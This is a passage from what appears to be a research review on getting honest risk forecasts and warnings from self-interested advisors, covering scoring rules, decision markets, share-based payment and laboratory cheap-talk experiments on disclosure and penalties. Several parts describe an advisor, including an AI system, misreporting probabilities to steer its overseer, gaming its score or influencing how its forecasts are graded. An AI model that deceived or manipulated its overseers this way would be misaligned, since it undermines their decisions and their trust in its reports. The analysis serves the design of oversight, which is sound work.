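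Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate. If there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, the overseer can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. Such a rule makes the score respond much more to small errors than to how predictable the event is. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be this close to accurate. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also modeled forecasts of yes-or-no events, included audits, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

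An overseer can avoid self-defeating forecasts by asking what would happen under each possible response. The Covid forecaster can correctly say that there will be a surge without distancing and none with it. Boeken and colleagues proved that an accurate forecast of this kind always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. But the overseer sees only the result of the response it chooses, which gives the advisor another way to manipulate the score.

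### Steering the overseer to a predictable option

Suppose an overseer must choose between two options. The true probability of an incident is 0.30 with option A and 0.95 with option B. The advisor knows both probabilities and gives a forecast for each option. The overseer picks the option with the lower forecast and applies the Brier penalty only to that forecast.

| Advisor's forecasts | Overseer's choice | True probability of an incident | Advisor's expected penalty |
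|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 for A, 0.95 for B | A | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 for A, 0.95 for B | B | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Lying about A more than triples the risk and cuts the advisor's penalty by more than three-quarters. The overseer never tries A, so it doesn't discover the lie, and the forecast for B looks excellent. An advisor who wants a reputation for accuracy has the same incentive to lie.

The advisor in this example doesn't care whether an incident happens, so its bias comes entirely from the payment. When the overseer can only stop an activity or let it go ahead, the direction of the bias depends on what the overseer pays after a stop. Suppose the advisor earns 1 minus the Brier penalty. If the overseer also rewards the correct forecast that a stopped activity will cause no incident, the advisor earns the full 1 after every stop and has a reason to exaggerate the danger. If the overseer pays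 nothing after a stop, an advisor who believes the chance of an incident is 50% earns more by reporting 10%. The overseer then lets the activity go ahead, and the advisor earns 0.59 on average instead of nothing.

Markets in such forecasts have a similar flaw. Robin Hanson suggested running one prediction market for each possible decision and cancelling the bets on the decisions not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), which credits Othman and Sandholm (2010) with first noticing the problem, describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of a profit and wind two-fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third. An honest correction would make the company choose wind, and the trader would earn nothing, because the trader hasn't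 improved the forecast for wind. If the trader corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the trader earns an expected 2/9 for the correction.

### Trying the rejected option at random

The repair that Chen and colleagues analyse gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the score by that chance. Suppose that 99% of the time the overseer takes the option that looks safer, and 1% of the time the other. A penalty that applies 1% of the time but is 100 times as large has the same expected value as one that always applies. The advisor's expected penalty is therefore the sum of the expected penalties for both options, whichever one looks safer. For an honest advisor, this total is 0.21 + 0.0475, or about 0.26. Claiming 0.99 for A raises it to 0.73.

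Chen and colleagues compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every topic if any question might be marked and the questions less likely to be marked count for proportionately more.

The method makes payments erratic. In the example, an honest advisor would owe a penalty of about 90 if the overseer happened to try B and no incident followed, whereas the penalty for a forecast about A could hardly exceed 1. In a market, the operator bears this risk. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that would shift it to a third party.

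The random trial is unacceptable when the decision could be catastrophic. Suppose a disaster would do 10,000 times as much harm as stopping, and an honest advisor puts its probability at 90%. Going ahead in one such case out of 1,000 adds an average loss of about nine times the loss from stopping. To keep the added loss to 1% of the loss from stopping, the overseer could go ahead in only one case out of 900,000, and would have to multiply the score by 900,000. A large enough catastrophe might also leave nobody to make or receive the payment.

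The overseer would also have good reason to break its promise, because once it believes the warning, it gains nothing from the trial in that case. Chen and colleagues concede that the threat may not be credible. If the advisor doesn't believe the threat, it can again lie about the options it expects the overseer to reject. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) makes the same objection and adds that training an AI system this way would take enormous amounts of data if the probabilities were very small.

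### Paying by results

The overseer can instead ask for a recommendation, follow it, and pay the advisor based on the outcome. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from degenerate cases, every payment rule that reliably makes it optimal for the advisor to give the best recommendation amounts to giving or selling the advisor shares in the overseer's project.

Suppose the overseer loses 10 units if it stops and 100 if there is a disaster. An advisor who bears 1% of these losses loses 0.1 if the overseer stops and an average of p if it goes ahead, where p is the probability of disaster. The advisor therefore prefers to stop when p is above 10%, which is also the overseer's threshold. The overseer never has to take the dangerous option to test the advice.

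Selling shares can also reveal how large the risk is. Suppose that, in the choice between A and B, a share pays 1 if there is no incident and 0 otherwise. The overseer sells shares in small fractions, at a price per share equal to the number of shares already sold. An advisor who recommends A buys until the price reaches 0.7, the expected value of a share, and makes a profit of 0.245 on average. Recommending B would earn it only about 0.001, so it recommends A, and its purchase of 0.7 of a share reveals that the risk of an incident under A is 30%.

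Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that, with more than two outcomes, these rules can give the advisor a positive incentive to reveal the expected value of the recommended action, but not the probability of each outcome. An overseer could learn that a plan is worth 70 units on average without learning whether it carries a small chance of catastrophe. If the overseer also paid for accuracy about particular outcomes, the advisor would again favour more predictable plans.

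Advisors also must not profit from the project's failure, because they could then gain by recommending a bad plan. The overseer therefore cannot reward a critic with a bet against the project if it also relies on that critic to decide whether to go ahead. Hudson also objects that the overseer must put a value on every possible outcome, which is often difficult, and that the scheme can fail if an outcome changes the overseer's values or its ability to report honestly.

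Boeken and colleagues combine a share in the results with a bonus for accuracy. This works if the overseer knows that the best option beats every other by at least a certain amount and keeps the bonus small enough. In the example, A gives a 0.70 chance of avoiding an incident and B gives 0.05, a difference of 0.65. Steering the overseer to B would improve the advisor's Brier score by 0.1625. The bonus can therefore weight accuracy up to four times as heavily as the result before the advisor prefers B. If the two options were almost equally good, the bonus would have to be tiny.

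### Taking away the reward for predictability

If the same decision comes up many times, the overseer can estimate how unpredictable the outcomes are and leave that part out of the penalty. After trying an option n times and seeing incidents in a share q of them, it can charge

(q − f)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1).

Boeken and colleagues show that the average of this charge is exactly (p − f)². An honest advisor therefore expects to pay nothing whether the overseer chooses A or B, so it gains nothing by steering the choice. However, it can lie about the option the overseer rejects without being charged. The method needs at least two results for each option the overseer tries, so it can't help with a single, irreversible decision.

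Hudson solves this by making two or more advisors compete. Each advisor's reward is its own score minus the average of the others' scores. An advisor that steers the overseer to a more predictable option improves every advisor's score, so it gains no advantage. Suppose also that the overseer believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If one advisor claims 0.99 for A and the other honestly says 0.30, the overseer still chooses A, and the liar scores 0.48 lower on average than the honest advisor. Hudson proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition ensures that the overseer takes its preferred action and gets an honest forecast for it.

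Hudson also trained small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. Networks trained on ordinary scores became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, because they learned to steer the decision-maker's choice. Networks trained to compete kept improving on both measures, and the decision-maker did better. Hudson's proofs assume all the advisors have the same information, which is more plausible for two copies of an AI system than for a company and its critics.

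### When the decision is worth more than the payment

All these schemes assume that the advisor cares only about its payment. A scoring rule cannot deter a lie if the decision the lie would win is worth more to the advisor than the most it could lose through the score.

Even a score with a much larger maximum penalty may not be enough. Suppose a company loses 20 units whenever the overseer delays its product. The overseer orders a delay if the probability that a certain criminal group will attack this year is above 5%, and it will learn whether the group attacked even if it orders a delay. The company pays 2,000 times the Brier penalty. If the true probability is p, reporting 5% instead raises the average penalty by 2,000(p − 0.05)². This is less than 20 for any p between 5% and 15%, so the company conceals every danger in that range. To narrow the range to a single percentage point, the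 overseer would have to charge 200,000 times the Brier penalty, a multiplier 10,000 times the company's stake in the decision.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, shows that the overseer can restore honesty by compensating the advisor for its interest in the decision. Here the overseer would pay the company 20 units for each delay, on top of the score. But the overseer has to know the stake. If it pays only 18, the company conceals dangers between 5% and about 8%. If it pays 22, the company raises false alarms about dangers as low as 2%. Boutilier proves that limited uncertainty about the stake causes only limited harm, because the mistakes fall near the threshold, where a wrong decision does the overseer little damage. But an overseer can't calculate the compensation for an AI system whose aims it doesn't know, and a campaigner may refuse payment of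 any size.

The advisor may also be able to influence how the overseer grades its forecast. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies advice in ordinary language, which an AI model might both act on and grade. Honest advice survives if

γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is how much more the advisor earns from honesty than from its best lie when the grading is independent, and D is its interest in the decision. L measures how strongly the payment depends on the grade, and ε measures how far the advisor's own report can shift that grade. Doubling the payments doubles γ and L but leaves D unchanged. If γ is 0.10, L is 1 and ε is 0.02, large enough payments can outweigh any fixed interest in the decision. If ε is 0.06, no payment is large enough, because the gain from influencing the grade grows faster than the reward for honesty as payments rise. An overseer who pays a developer for accurate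 risk forecasts therefore needs someone other than the developer to decide whether the forecasts came true.

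## Laboratory experiments: how people send and read biased advice

Economists began testing Crawford and Sobel's predictions in the 1990s by paying people small sums to play the game. The first test was *An Experimental Study of Strategic Information Transmission* (1995), in which Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji paired four advisors at random with four overseers in each of twelve rounds. The advisor saw one of four numbers and could name a single number or an unbroken range, such as 2 to 3. The overseer then picked a number. Blume, Lai and Lim report in their survey that as the players' interests diverged, the overseers' picks matched the true number less well and the overseers earned less, as the theory predicts. Several equilibria fitted people's choices when the conflict was mild, but none did when it was stronger.

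### A typical experiment

Many later experiments resemble the one in *Pinocchio's Pupil* (2010) by Wang, Spezio and Camerer. Hsieh and Wang (2016) repeated it in *Cheap Talk Games* with 118 students in Taiwan, half of them advisors and half overseers. The computer formed new pairs at random each round, which made it hard to build a reputation. The advisor saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent the overseer a message naming any number in that range. The overseer then chose a number, and earned 110 points for matching the true one, 90 for missing it by one and 57 for missing it by two. The advisor earned points on the same scale, but for how close the overseer's choice came to the true number plus a bias of 0, 1 or 2. Both players knew the bias. If the numbers stand for levels of danger, an advisor with a bias of 2 is an alarmist who wants a danger of 1 treated as a 3.

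| Bias | Correlation between true number and overseer's choice | Correlation in the most informative equilibrium | Overseer's average points | Points in that equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 109 | 110 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 89 | 91 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0 | 78 | 81 |

Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, name two findings that have held up over 25 years of such experiments. Less information gets through as interests diverge, but advisors still reveal more than equilibrium theory predicts, which economists call *overcommunication*. Advisors tend to add something to the truth instead of sorting the facts into intervals as the theory predicts, so an overseer can still infer part of the truth.

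The table shows both patterns, but overcommunication isn't universal. With a bias of 2, theory allows only babbling, yet some information got through, which suggests that people are more candid than theory predicts when the conflict is severe. With a bias of 1, the players fell short of the best equilibrium, in which the advisor distinguishes a 1 from everything higher. People seem to coordinate less well than theory allows when the conflict is moderate.

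Hsieh and Wang also ran a version with only three numbers and a bias of 1, where babbling is again the only equilibrium. Likelihood ratios can be calculated from their counts over 1,542 rounds. Advisors sent the message "3" in 83% of the rounds when the number was 3 and in 66% of the others, a ratio of 1.3. They sent "1" in 19% of the rounds when the number was 1 and in 7% of the others, a ratio of 2.7. A reassuring message from these alarmist advisors was therefore better evidence than an alarming one. The overseers acted as though they understood this, since 69% of them chose 1 after a "1", but only 18% chose 3 after a "3".

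### Overseers who believe too much

Overseers do less well when they must put a monetary value on a self-interested claim. In the experiment in *Cheap Talk, Fraud, and Adverse Selection in Financial Markets* (Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, 1999), sellers knew whether an asset's quality was low, medium or high. The buyer didn't know and made a bid, which the seller could accept or refuse. Owners of good assets will refuse a low bid that owners of bad ones would accept, so a sensible buyer bids very little and trade breaks down. Letting the seller describe the asset should make no difference, because every seller would call it good.

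Sellers' descriptions of the asset made a large difference in the laboratory, where each participant played 22 rounds and alternated between buying and selling. Even with their own experience as sellers, buyers believed over-optimistic descriptions and often bid more than the asset was worth. More trades took place as a result, which raised the total earnings of buyers and sellers together. Blume, Lai and Lim explain that these extra trades came mainly from gullible buyers' high bids, not from sellers' honesty. An overseer who hears a developer's assurances is in much the same position as these buyers.

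*Evolution of Communication with Partial Common Interest* (2001), by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, describes a similar habit in a game with three possible facts and five actions. Groups of six advisors and six overseers played 20 rounds with shared interests, then 40 with partly conflicting ones. In one version, each message recommended an action. Some recommendations revealed which fact the advisor had seen, and the overseer could then have earned more by taking a different action. Many overseers kept following the recommendation even then.

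The advisors changed more than the overseers. Early on, some advisors recommended what was best for the overseer but worse for themselves. By the end of the 40 rounds, almost all either asked for what they wanted or imitated an advisor who had seen a different fact. The early rounds with common interests may have taught the overseers to trust recommendations, much as Sobel's enemy builds credibility before using it.

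In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), Cai and Wang ran an experiment with five possible facts and nine actions. Advisors were more truthful and overseers more trusting than equilibrium predicts, yet average payoffs stayed close to the equilibrium level. Cai and Wang attribute this to candid advisors and trusting overseers often not being paired with each other. Overseers lose when they trust an exaggerator or doubt an honest advisor.

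In the Taiwanese experiment, payoffs were slightly lower than in equilibrium. With a bias of 2, overseers averaged 78 points, but they would have averaged 81 if they had ignored every message and always chosen 3. The messages contained some information, but the overseers' responses to them, including plain mistakes, lost more points than the information gained.

### Why advisors reveal so much

One explanation is that people start from the truth and think only a step or two ahead. Economists call this *level-k reasoning*, where k is the number of steps. In the game with three numbers and a bias of 1, the simplest advisor reports the number it sees. An advisor who thinks one step ahead expects the overseer to believe the message, so it adds 1 and reports 2, 3 and 3 for the three numbers. An overseer who expects this subtracts 1. An advisor who thinks a further step ahead expects the subtraction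 and always says 3, which is babbling. A population containing all these advisors will send messages that are exaggerated but still informative.

Hsieh and Wang sorted their 59 advisors by the rule that best fitted their messages. In the game with five numbers, 14% told the truth, 39% exaggerated by one step and 47% by two. With three numbers, the share who exaggerated by two steps rose to 63%. Simpler games may make advisors less honest, but all the advisors played the simpler game second and could have learned from the first.

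The other main explanation is that people dislike lying. Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) found that advisors lied more often when they had more to gain or when the lie did the other person less harm. People were also less willing to take money from someone by lying than to take the same amount without lying. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, covers experiments in which people report private information to the experimenter and earn more for some reports than for others. Many people pass up money they could get by lying, or lie less than they could. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people both prefer to tell the truth and want to look honest.

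Physiological measurements haven't settled the question. Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked advisors' eyes and found that their pupils widened more around the time they sent a more deceptive message. The widening could come from guilt or from the mental effort of working out a lie.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tried to separate the two explanations in an experiment with 240 students in Hong Kong. In the main game, the advisor saw whether a colour was blue or green and could say "blue", "green" or "either". The overseer then chose X, Y or Z, and both players' payoffs depended on this choice and the colour.

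| Overseer's choice | Advisor's payoff if blue | Overseer's payoff if blue | Advisor's payoff if green | Overseer's payoff if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the only equilibrium outcome, the overseer ignores the message and chooses Z, for a payoff of 50. Overseers in the experiment averaged 57.6. When the colour was blue, 93% of advisors said "blue". When it was green, 4% said "green", 43% falsely said "blue" and 53% said "either". Few advisors who saw blue said "either", so the colour was green 92% of the time when advisors gave that answer.

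To find out what people were thinking, Lafky and colleagues had 160 of the students work in pairs and write to each other about what to do before choosing. Only 7% of the advisors' predictions about the overseer matched equilibrium, but 85% of their messages were the ones that would earn them the most if their predictions were right. Of their written explanations, 95% mentioned payoffs and 6% mentioned a wish to be honest for its own sake. The advisors were also about as truthful when they knew the round wouldn't count towards the overseer's pay, so concern for the overseer explained little of their truthfulness.

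The same students were then asked to report the lower of two dice rolls. They earned more for higher reports, and lying deceived no other player. Only 28% of reports were true, and 58% were the largest possible lie. Advisors who were honest about the dice were somewhat less likely to have made false statements about the colour, with 89% of their messages literally true against 75% for the others. But they weren't significantly more likely to have named the colour they saw. Lafky and colleagues conclude that strategic thinking is the main cause of overcommunication. Wood (2016) also found that limited reasoning mattered more than honesty, though both played a part.

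This is good evidence that much apparent honesty is calculated, but the game was a weak test of how people behave when honesty would reduce their earnings. An advisor who saw green and expected the overseer to take messages literally would earn the most, 50, by sending the vague but true message "either", compared with 30 for lying and 10 for saying "green". Some advisors even use the truth to deceive. Sutter (2009) found that many advisors in Gneezy's game told the truth because they expected the overseer to disbelieve it.

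People do not always reveal more than they need to, however. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) studied advisors who wanted an evaluator to think them well informed and who had no stake in any decision. The advisors often misreported, even where a truthful equilibrium existed. The wish to look expert can therefore distort advice even when there is no conflict over what to do.

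### Free text instead of numbers

In most of these experiments, the advisor chooses a message from a short menu, usually of numbers. Real warnings come in sentences, which can be vague, evasive or pleading. Minozzi and Woon suspected that the menus caused overcommunication, because an advisor who must name an exact number can't easily say something like "fairly high". They recruited 74 people in Pittsburgh, mostly students, and had half the groups send numbers and the other half type whatever they liked.

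The advisor saw a number between −100 and 100 and wanted the overseer to choose a number 80 above it in the first 15 rounds and 40 above it in the last 15. With a bias of 80, babbling is the only equilibrium. With a bias of 40, an advisor can at best say whether the number is above or below −80. The table gives the average distance between the overseer's choice and the true number, with the equilibrium figures derived from the rules of the game.

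| Bias | Numbers only | Free text | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 47 | 50 |
| 40 | 37 | 30 | 41 |

Overcommunication persisted when people could type freely, and it seems to have increased. The correlation between the true number and the overseer's choice was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. About 72% of the typed messages named a precise value or action. Only 4% gave a range, the kind of message that best fits the theory, and 11% were irrelevant.

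With a bias of 80, free text raised advisors' earnings by about $1.16 a round, while the overseers' gain of $0.14 was too small to distinguish from chance. When advisors with the same bias sent numbers instead, overseers moved their choices an average of 29 points away from zero in response, yet came no closer to the truth than if they had chosen zero every time.

Minozzi and Woon argue that a dislike of lying should not depend on the format, so the difference favours limited strategic thinking as the explanation. This argument is not strong, because lying in one's own words may feel worse than moving a slider. They acknowledge that the dislike of lying may vary with the format. The experiment also had only three sessions of each kind, and the smaller bias always came second, when the players had more practice.

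### Advice about whether to pay for protection

The experiment closest to the overseer's problem, reported in Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), used an honest advisor. In it, 240 students each decided 100 times whether to pay for protection against a possible loss of 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens for half of them and 75 for the rest, so it was worth buying, on average, only when the chance of loss was above 25% or 75%, respectively. The chance changed every round and averaged 50%. A computer gave advice based on the true chance, and the students were told that following it would earn the most money on average.

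When protection costs 75 tokens, a student who knows only the average chance of loss should not buy it, so the useful message is a warning. When it costs 25 tokens, such a student should buy it, so the useful message is a reassurance. Bolton and Katok told some groups the chance of loss, gave others a plain recommendation, and gave others both or neither. The table shows how often students made the best choice given the true chance of loss.

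| Information given | Cost 75: paid when they should (after a warning) | Cost 75: went without when they should | Cost 25: paid when they should | Cost 25: went without when they should (after a reassurance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22% | 77% | 70% | 28% |
| Chance of loss | 88% | 81% | 78% | 94% |
| Recommendation | 62% | 86% | 87% | 68% |
| Both | 82% | 83% | 83% | 91% |

A plain recommendation worked best when it matched what people would have done anyway. When it went against the default, people disregarded it about a third of the time, and telling them the chance of loss worked much better. Giving both kept most of the benefit of each.

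The advice was better than this response suggests. Bolton and Katok's benchmark figures imply that the chances of loss were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If so, the chance of loss averaged 87.5% in the rounds with a warning. Students who received only the recommendation still ignored 38% of the warnings, although nobody had given them any reason to suspect the advisor's motives. An overseer may therefore fail to act on a warning for reasons other than distrust of its source.

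Bolton and Katok trace the difference to a *cry-wolf effect*, in which people lose faith in advice after it has been wrong. Their estimates imply that each earlier error reduced the odds of following advice to depart from the default by about 5%, or by about 9% for students who saw only recommendations. Errors didn't make students less willing to follow advice that agreed with the default. People who lose confidence in a forecast seem to fall back on what they would do without one. Practice made students more willing to depart from the default, so their overall willingness to do so did not fall over the 100 rounds.

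The name of the effect is slightly misleading, because Bolton and Katok counted every kind of error as a false alarm. When protection cost 75 tokens, the computer's advice would have been wrong in about 31 rounds out of 100. In about 28 of those rounds, it had told the student to go without protection and a loss followed. Only about three were false alarms in the ordinary sense. So the results show that errors in general make people less willing to depart from the default, but not that false alarms do more damage than missed dangers.

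In a second study, with 118 students at another university, Bolton and Katok tested whether explaining how the computer arrived at its recommendations would be enough. The explanation slightly weakened the cry-wolf effect but didn't significantly improve people's choices. Showing people the chance of loss made them more likely to heed warnings, whether or not they also read the explanation.

These results support Roulston and Smith's advice to give probabilities, especially when following a warning would mean changing course. But the computer had no reason to distort its figures. When Minozzi and Woon's advisors had a bias of 80 and could send only numbers, their messages rose by 1.6 points for every 10-point rise in the true value. An overseer who asks a biased advisor for a probability may get a figure that looks precise but carries very little information.

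### Small stakes and human scruples

The sums at stake were tiny. Bolton and Katok's students earned $17 on average and could lose at most 10 cents in any round. Ignoring a warning cost them little more than a cent on average. They could also learn from the outcomes of 100 decisions, whereas an overseer worried about a catastrophe may face only one. Nearly all the participants were students. In most of the experiments with biased advisors, the experimenter told the overseer exactly what the advisor stood to gain, which few real overseers know.

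Larger stakes could make advisors lie more or less. Gneezy's results suggest that advisors lie more when they have more to gain and less when the other person has more to lose. Both amounts are larger when a warning concerns a catastrophe.

The findings about overseers would probably matter with any advisor, since the overseer is still a person. People overpaid after flattering descriptions, followed recommendations that revealed a conflict of interest, and fell back on the default after errors. None of these habits depends on the advisor having a conscience, though people may read a machine's messages differently.

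An AI advisor may be less candid than the human advisors in these experiments. Human advisors sometimes tell the truth against their own interest, lie by less than the maximum, or choose a vague truth over a false statement. All three behaviours may depend on guilt or a wish to look honest, which an AI may lack. The part of overcommunication that comes from limited reasoning could also disappear if the AI thinks more steps ahead than a student does. An overseer who has learned from human advisors to discount claims moderately would then discount the AI's claims too little.

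## Experiments on remedies: disclosure, penalties, second advisors and debate

Patients and investors often don't know what their advisor stands to gain, and lawmakers commonly respond by making advisors disclose their conflicts of interest. Experimenters have tested whether people correct for an advisor's bias once they know about the conflict, and whether other remedies work better.

### Disclosing the conflict

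Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students at Carnegie Mellon University to estimate the value of the coins in six jars. The overseers glimpsed each jar from a distance and earned more for accurate estimates. The advisors could handle the jars and knew a range that contained the true value. In one group, advisors earned more when the overseer's estimate was accurate. In two others, advisors earned more when the estimate was high, and overseers learned this in only one of the two.

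*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) reports an experiment in which advisors suggested values for jars that held $18.16 on average. Advisors who earned more for accuracy suggested an average of $16.48. Advisors who earned more for high estimates suggested $20.16 when the overseer didn't know about the conflict and $24.16 when the overseer did. Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration, from $3.68 to $7.68 above the advice of unbiased advisors. Overseers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice too little and made worse estimates than those who didn't know about it.

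The advisors' behaviour has two main explanations. Advisors who expect the overseer to discount their advice may exaggerate more to make up for it. They may also feel freer to exaggerate once the overseer has had fair warning, an effect psychologists call *moral licensing*. The same three researchers examined both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

In the coin experiment, the harm from bias depends on how the overseers' errors are measured. Because nearly everyone underestimated the jars, the main measure compared the overseers' estimates with what unbiased advisors privately believed, which averaged $15.62. When errors were measured against the true value, an undisclosed conflict did no detectable harm, since the advisors' exaggeration offset the tendency to guess low. With disclosure, the advice exceeded the true value by $6.

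Robertson repeated the task online, with photographs of jars and simulated advice based on the averages from the original experiment. This design can show how overseers respond to different combinations of advice and disclosure, but not whether disclosure makes advisors give worse advice. Each group had about 40 to 115 people.

| What the overseer received | Overseer's average error |
|---|---|
| No advice | $9.76 |
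| Biased advice, conflict disclosed | $6.49 |
| Biased advice, nothing disclosed | $4.85 |
| Unbiased advice, with a false notice of a conflict | $4.77 |
| Unbiased advice, nothing disclosed | $4.71 |
| Unbiased advice, shared interest disclosed | $3.56 |
| One biased and one unbiased advisor, nothing disclosed | $3.97 |
| One biased and one unbiased advisor, both interests disclosed | $2.75 |

Even the worst advice was much better than none. An overseer who knows far less than the advisor could therefore be worse off after banning biased advice, unless someone else can provide advice instead.

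Robertson concludes that disclosing a conflict can lead people to discount good advice, since overseers given unbiased advice made larger errors when told the advisor had a conflict ($4.77) than when told the advisor shared their interests ($3.56). But overseers who were told nothing about the advisor's interests did about as badly as those told of a conflict. People seem to have been wary by default and reassured when told of a shared interest.

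More detailed disclosure didn't solve the problem. Robertson told some overseers that advisors with this conflict typically suggested $7.68 more than unbiased ones. They could have subtracted that amount, and a few did, but others ignored the advice. The group's average error was $6.95, no better than with a simple notice. The share of people who did at least as well as the typical overseer with an unbiased advisor rose from 11% to 21%, so the dollar figure may have helped some people and confused others. Disclosing the conflict before the advice instead of after it reduced errors on the first jar, but not clearly across all six jars.

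Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain in which people felt pressure to follow advice they distrusted, because refusing it would imply that the advisor was corrupt. The pressure eased when people could reject the advice without the advisor knowing. A regulator who has to work with the same company for years may feel similar pressure.

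### A second opinion from an unbiased advisor

Adding an unbiased advisor produced the largest improvement in Robertson's experiment. With both advisors' interests disclosed, the average error was 58% lower than with the biased advisor alone. Disclosure helped here because overseers then knew which advisor to believe. Without disclosure, the error with two advisors was $3.97 instead of $2.75.

Overseers also made smaller errors when the unbiased advisor spoke second (an average of $2.75) than when the biased advisor did ($3.56). An overseer who hears from both a company and an independent expert may therefore benefit from hearing the expert last.

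These results show what an ideal second opinion could achieve, because the unbiased advisor knew as much as the biased one and its advice was free. The biased advisor was simulated and couldn't respond to the competition. A real one might exaggerate less or attack the other advisor's competence. Robertson also found that people were poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice, so they may not seek it out or pay for it.

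### Penalties for bad advice

Other experimenters have found that disclosure does less harm, or even helps, when advisors have something to lose. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, paired 202 students as advisors and investors. The advisor knew that a hidden number lay between 26 and 50, while the investor knew only that it was between 1 and 100. The advisor suggested a number, and the investor then made an estimate and bet up to 100 points on it. The bet doubled if the estimate was within 10 of the true number, which was 32, and otherwise lost half its value. The advisor earned a bonus of 40% of the investor's estimate, but only if the investor placed a bet.

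In some groups, investors could also choose to penalize bad advice. An investor who chose this and then lost the bet gave up 10 points, and the advisor lost 25 points if the suggestion had been more than 10 away from the truth.

| Arrangement | Advisor's average distance from honest advice (38) | Investor's average error | Investor's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither disclosure nor penalties | 20 | 22 | 93 |
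| Penalties only | 20 | 23 | 102 |
| Disclosure only | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Disclosure and penalties | 10 | 14 | 134 |

Disclosure didn't increase exaggeration here, perhaps because investors could refuse to bet. Without penalties, 22% of investors who knew about the conflict refused, compared with none of those who didn't. Investors who did bet still relied heavily on the advice and adjusted it far too little in every group.

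The threat of a penalty seems to have worked even though few investors used it. An advisor who raised the investor's estimate by 40 points gained 16 points. Only 15% of investors in the group with disclosure and penalties chose to penalize bad advice, so the penalty took less than 4 points from advisors on average. Advisors would still have gained by exaggerating, as long as the investor placed a bet. They may have expected more investors to punish them, or may have wanted to avoid the risk.

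The evidence for combining disclosure with penalties is suggestive but not strong. Church and Kuang found that advice was less biased with both remedies than in the other three groups taken together. But each group had only 21 to 31 advisors, whose advice varied widely, and the five-point difference between disclosure alone and disclosure with penalties could easily be due to chance.

The penalty was also unrealistically accurate, as Church and Kuang acknowledge. Investors could be sure they were punishing bad advice, whereas a real overseer often can't tell whether an advisor was biased or unlucky. Cain and Banker raise a similar objection to an experiment by Koch and Schmidt (2010), in which disclosure reduced bias when advisors could build reputations. Many of those advisors gave figures outside a narrow range they knew contained the truth, and the overseers often learned this afterwards.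 In the original coin experiment, the range was wide enough for advisors to exaggerate without telling an obvious lie.

Cain has a stake in this dispute as an author of the original experiment, but the distinction matters for warnings about uncertain dangers. If the evidence is consistent with a risk from 1% to 20%, a company that reports 2% hasn't told a provable lie. The company may believe the figure, since conflicts of interest can bias people's judgement without their noticing. A penalty for deliberate lies wouldn't deter this kind of error.

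In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisors had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients.

### Verifiable evidence and commitment

An overseer can also limit what the advisor can say. Fréchette and colleagues tested their model of communication by varying whether the advisor's messages were verifiable and how firmly the advisor could commit to a reporting rule in advance. In their theory, verifiability should not affect how much the overseer learns when the advisor is fully committed.

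As the model predicts, more commitment made unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable ones less so. But some advisors underused their power to commit, revealing more than predicted when messages were verifiable and less when they weren't. Fréchette and colleagues call this *commitment blindness*. An advisor who ignores the power to commit doesn't promise to withhold verifiable evidence, and so reveals too much of it. With unverifiable messages, the same advisor misses the chance to gain credibility by promising to be truthful some of the time.

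The overseer therefore learned more from verifiable messages than from unverifiable ones, even where the theory predicted a smaller difference or none. This is a practical reason to ask for evidence even from an advisor who has publicly committed to a reporting rule. However, the advantage depends on advisors making a mistake that a company with experienced lawyers or a capable AI system may not make.

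### Two biased advisors

An overseer who can't find an unbiased second advisor may still learn from two biased ones. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested Battaglini's idea that each advisor can be honest about the part of a decision on which it agrees with the overseer. In the experiment, 492 students in Taiwan each played 50 rounds.

The correct answer was one of four squares in a two-by-two grid. Two advisors saw the correct square and each recommended a square to the overseer, who earned the most for choosing correctly. Neither advisor ever liked the correct square best. But if the overseer took the row from one advisor and the column from the other, both could be truthful, because each did best by reporting their part honestly when the overseer learned the other part correctly.

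| Arrangement | How often the overseer chose the correct square |
|---|---|
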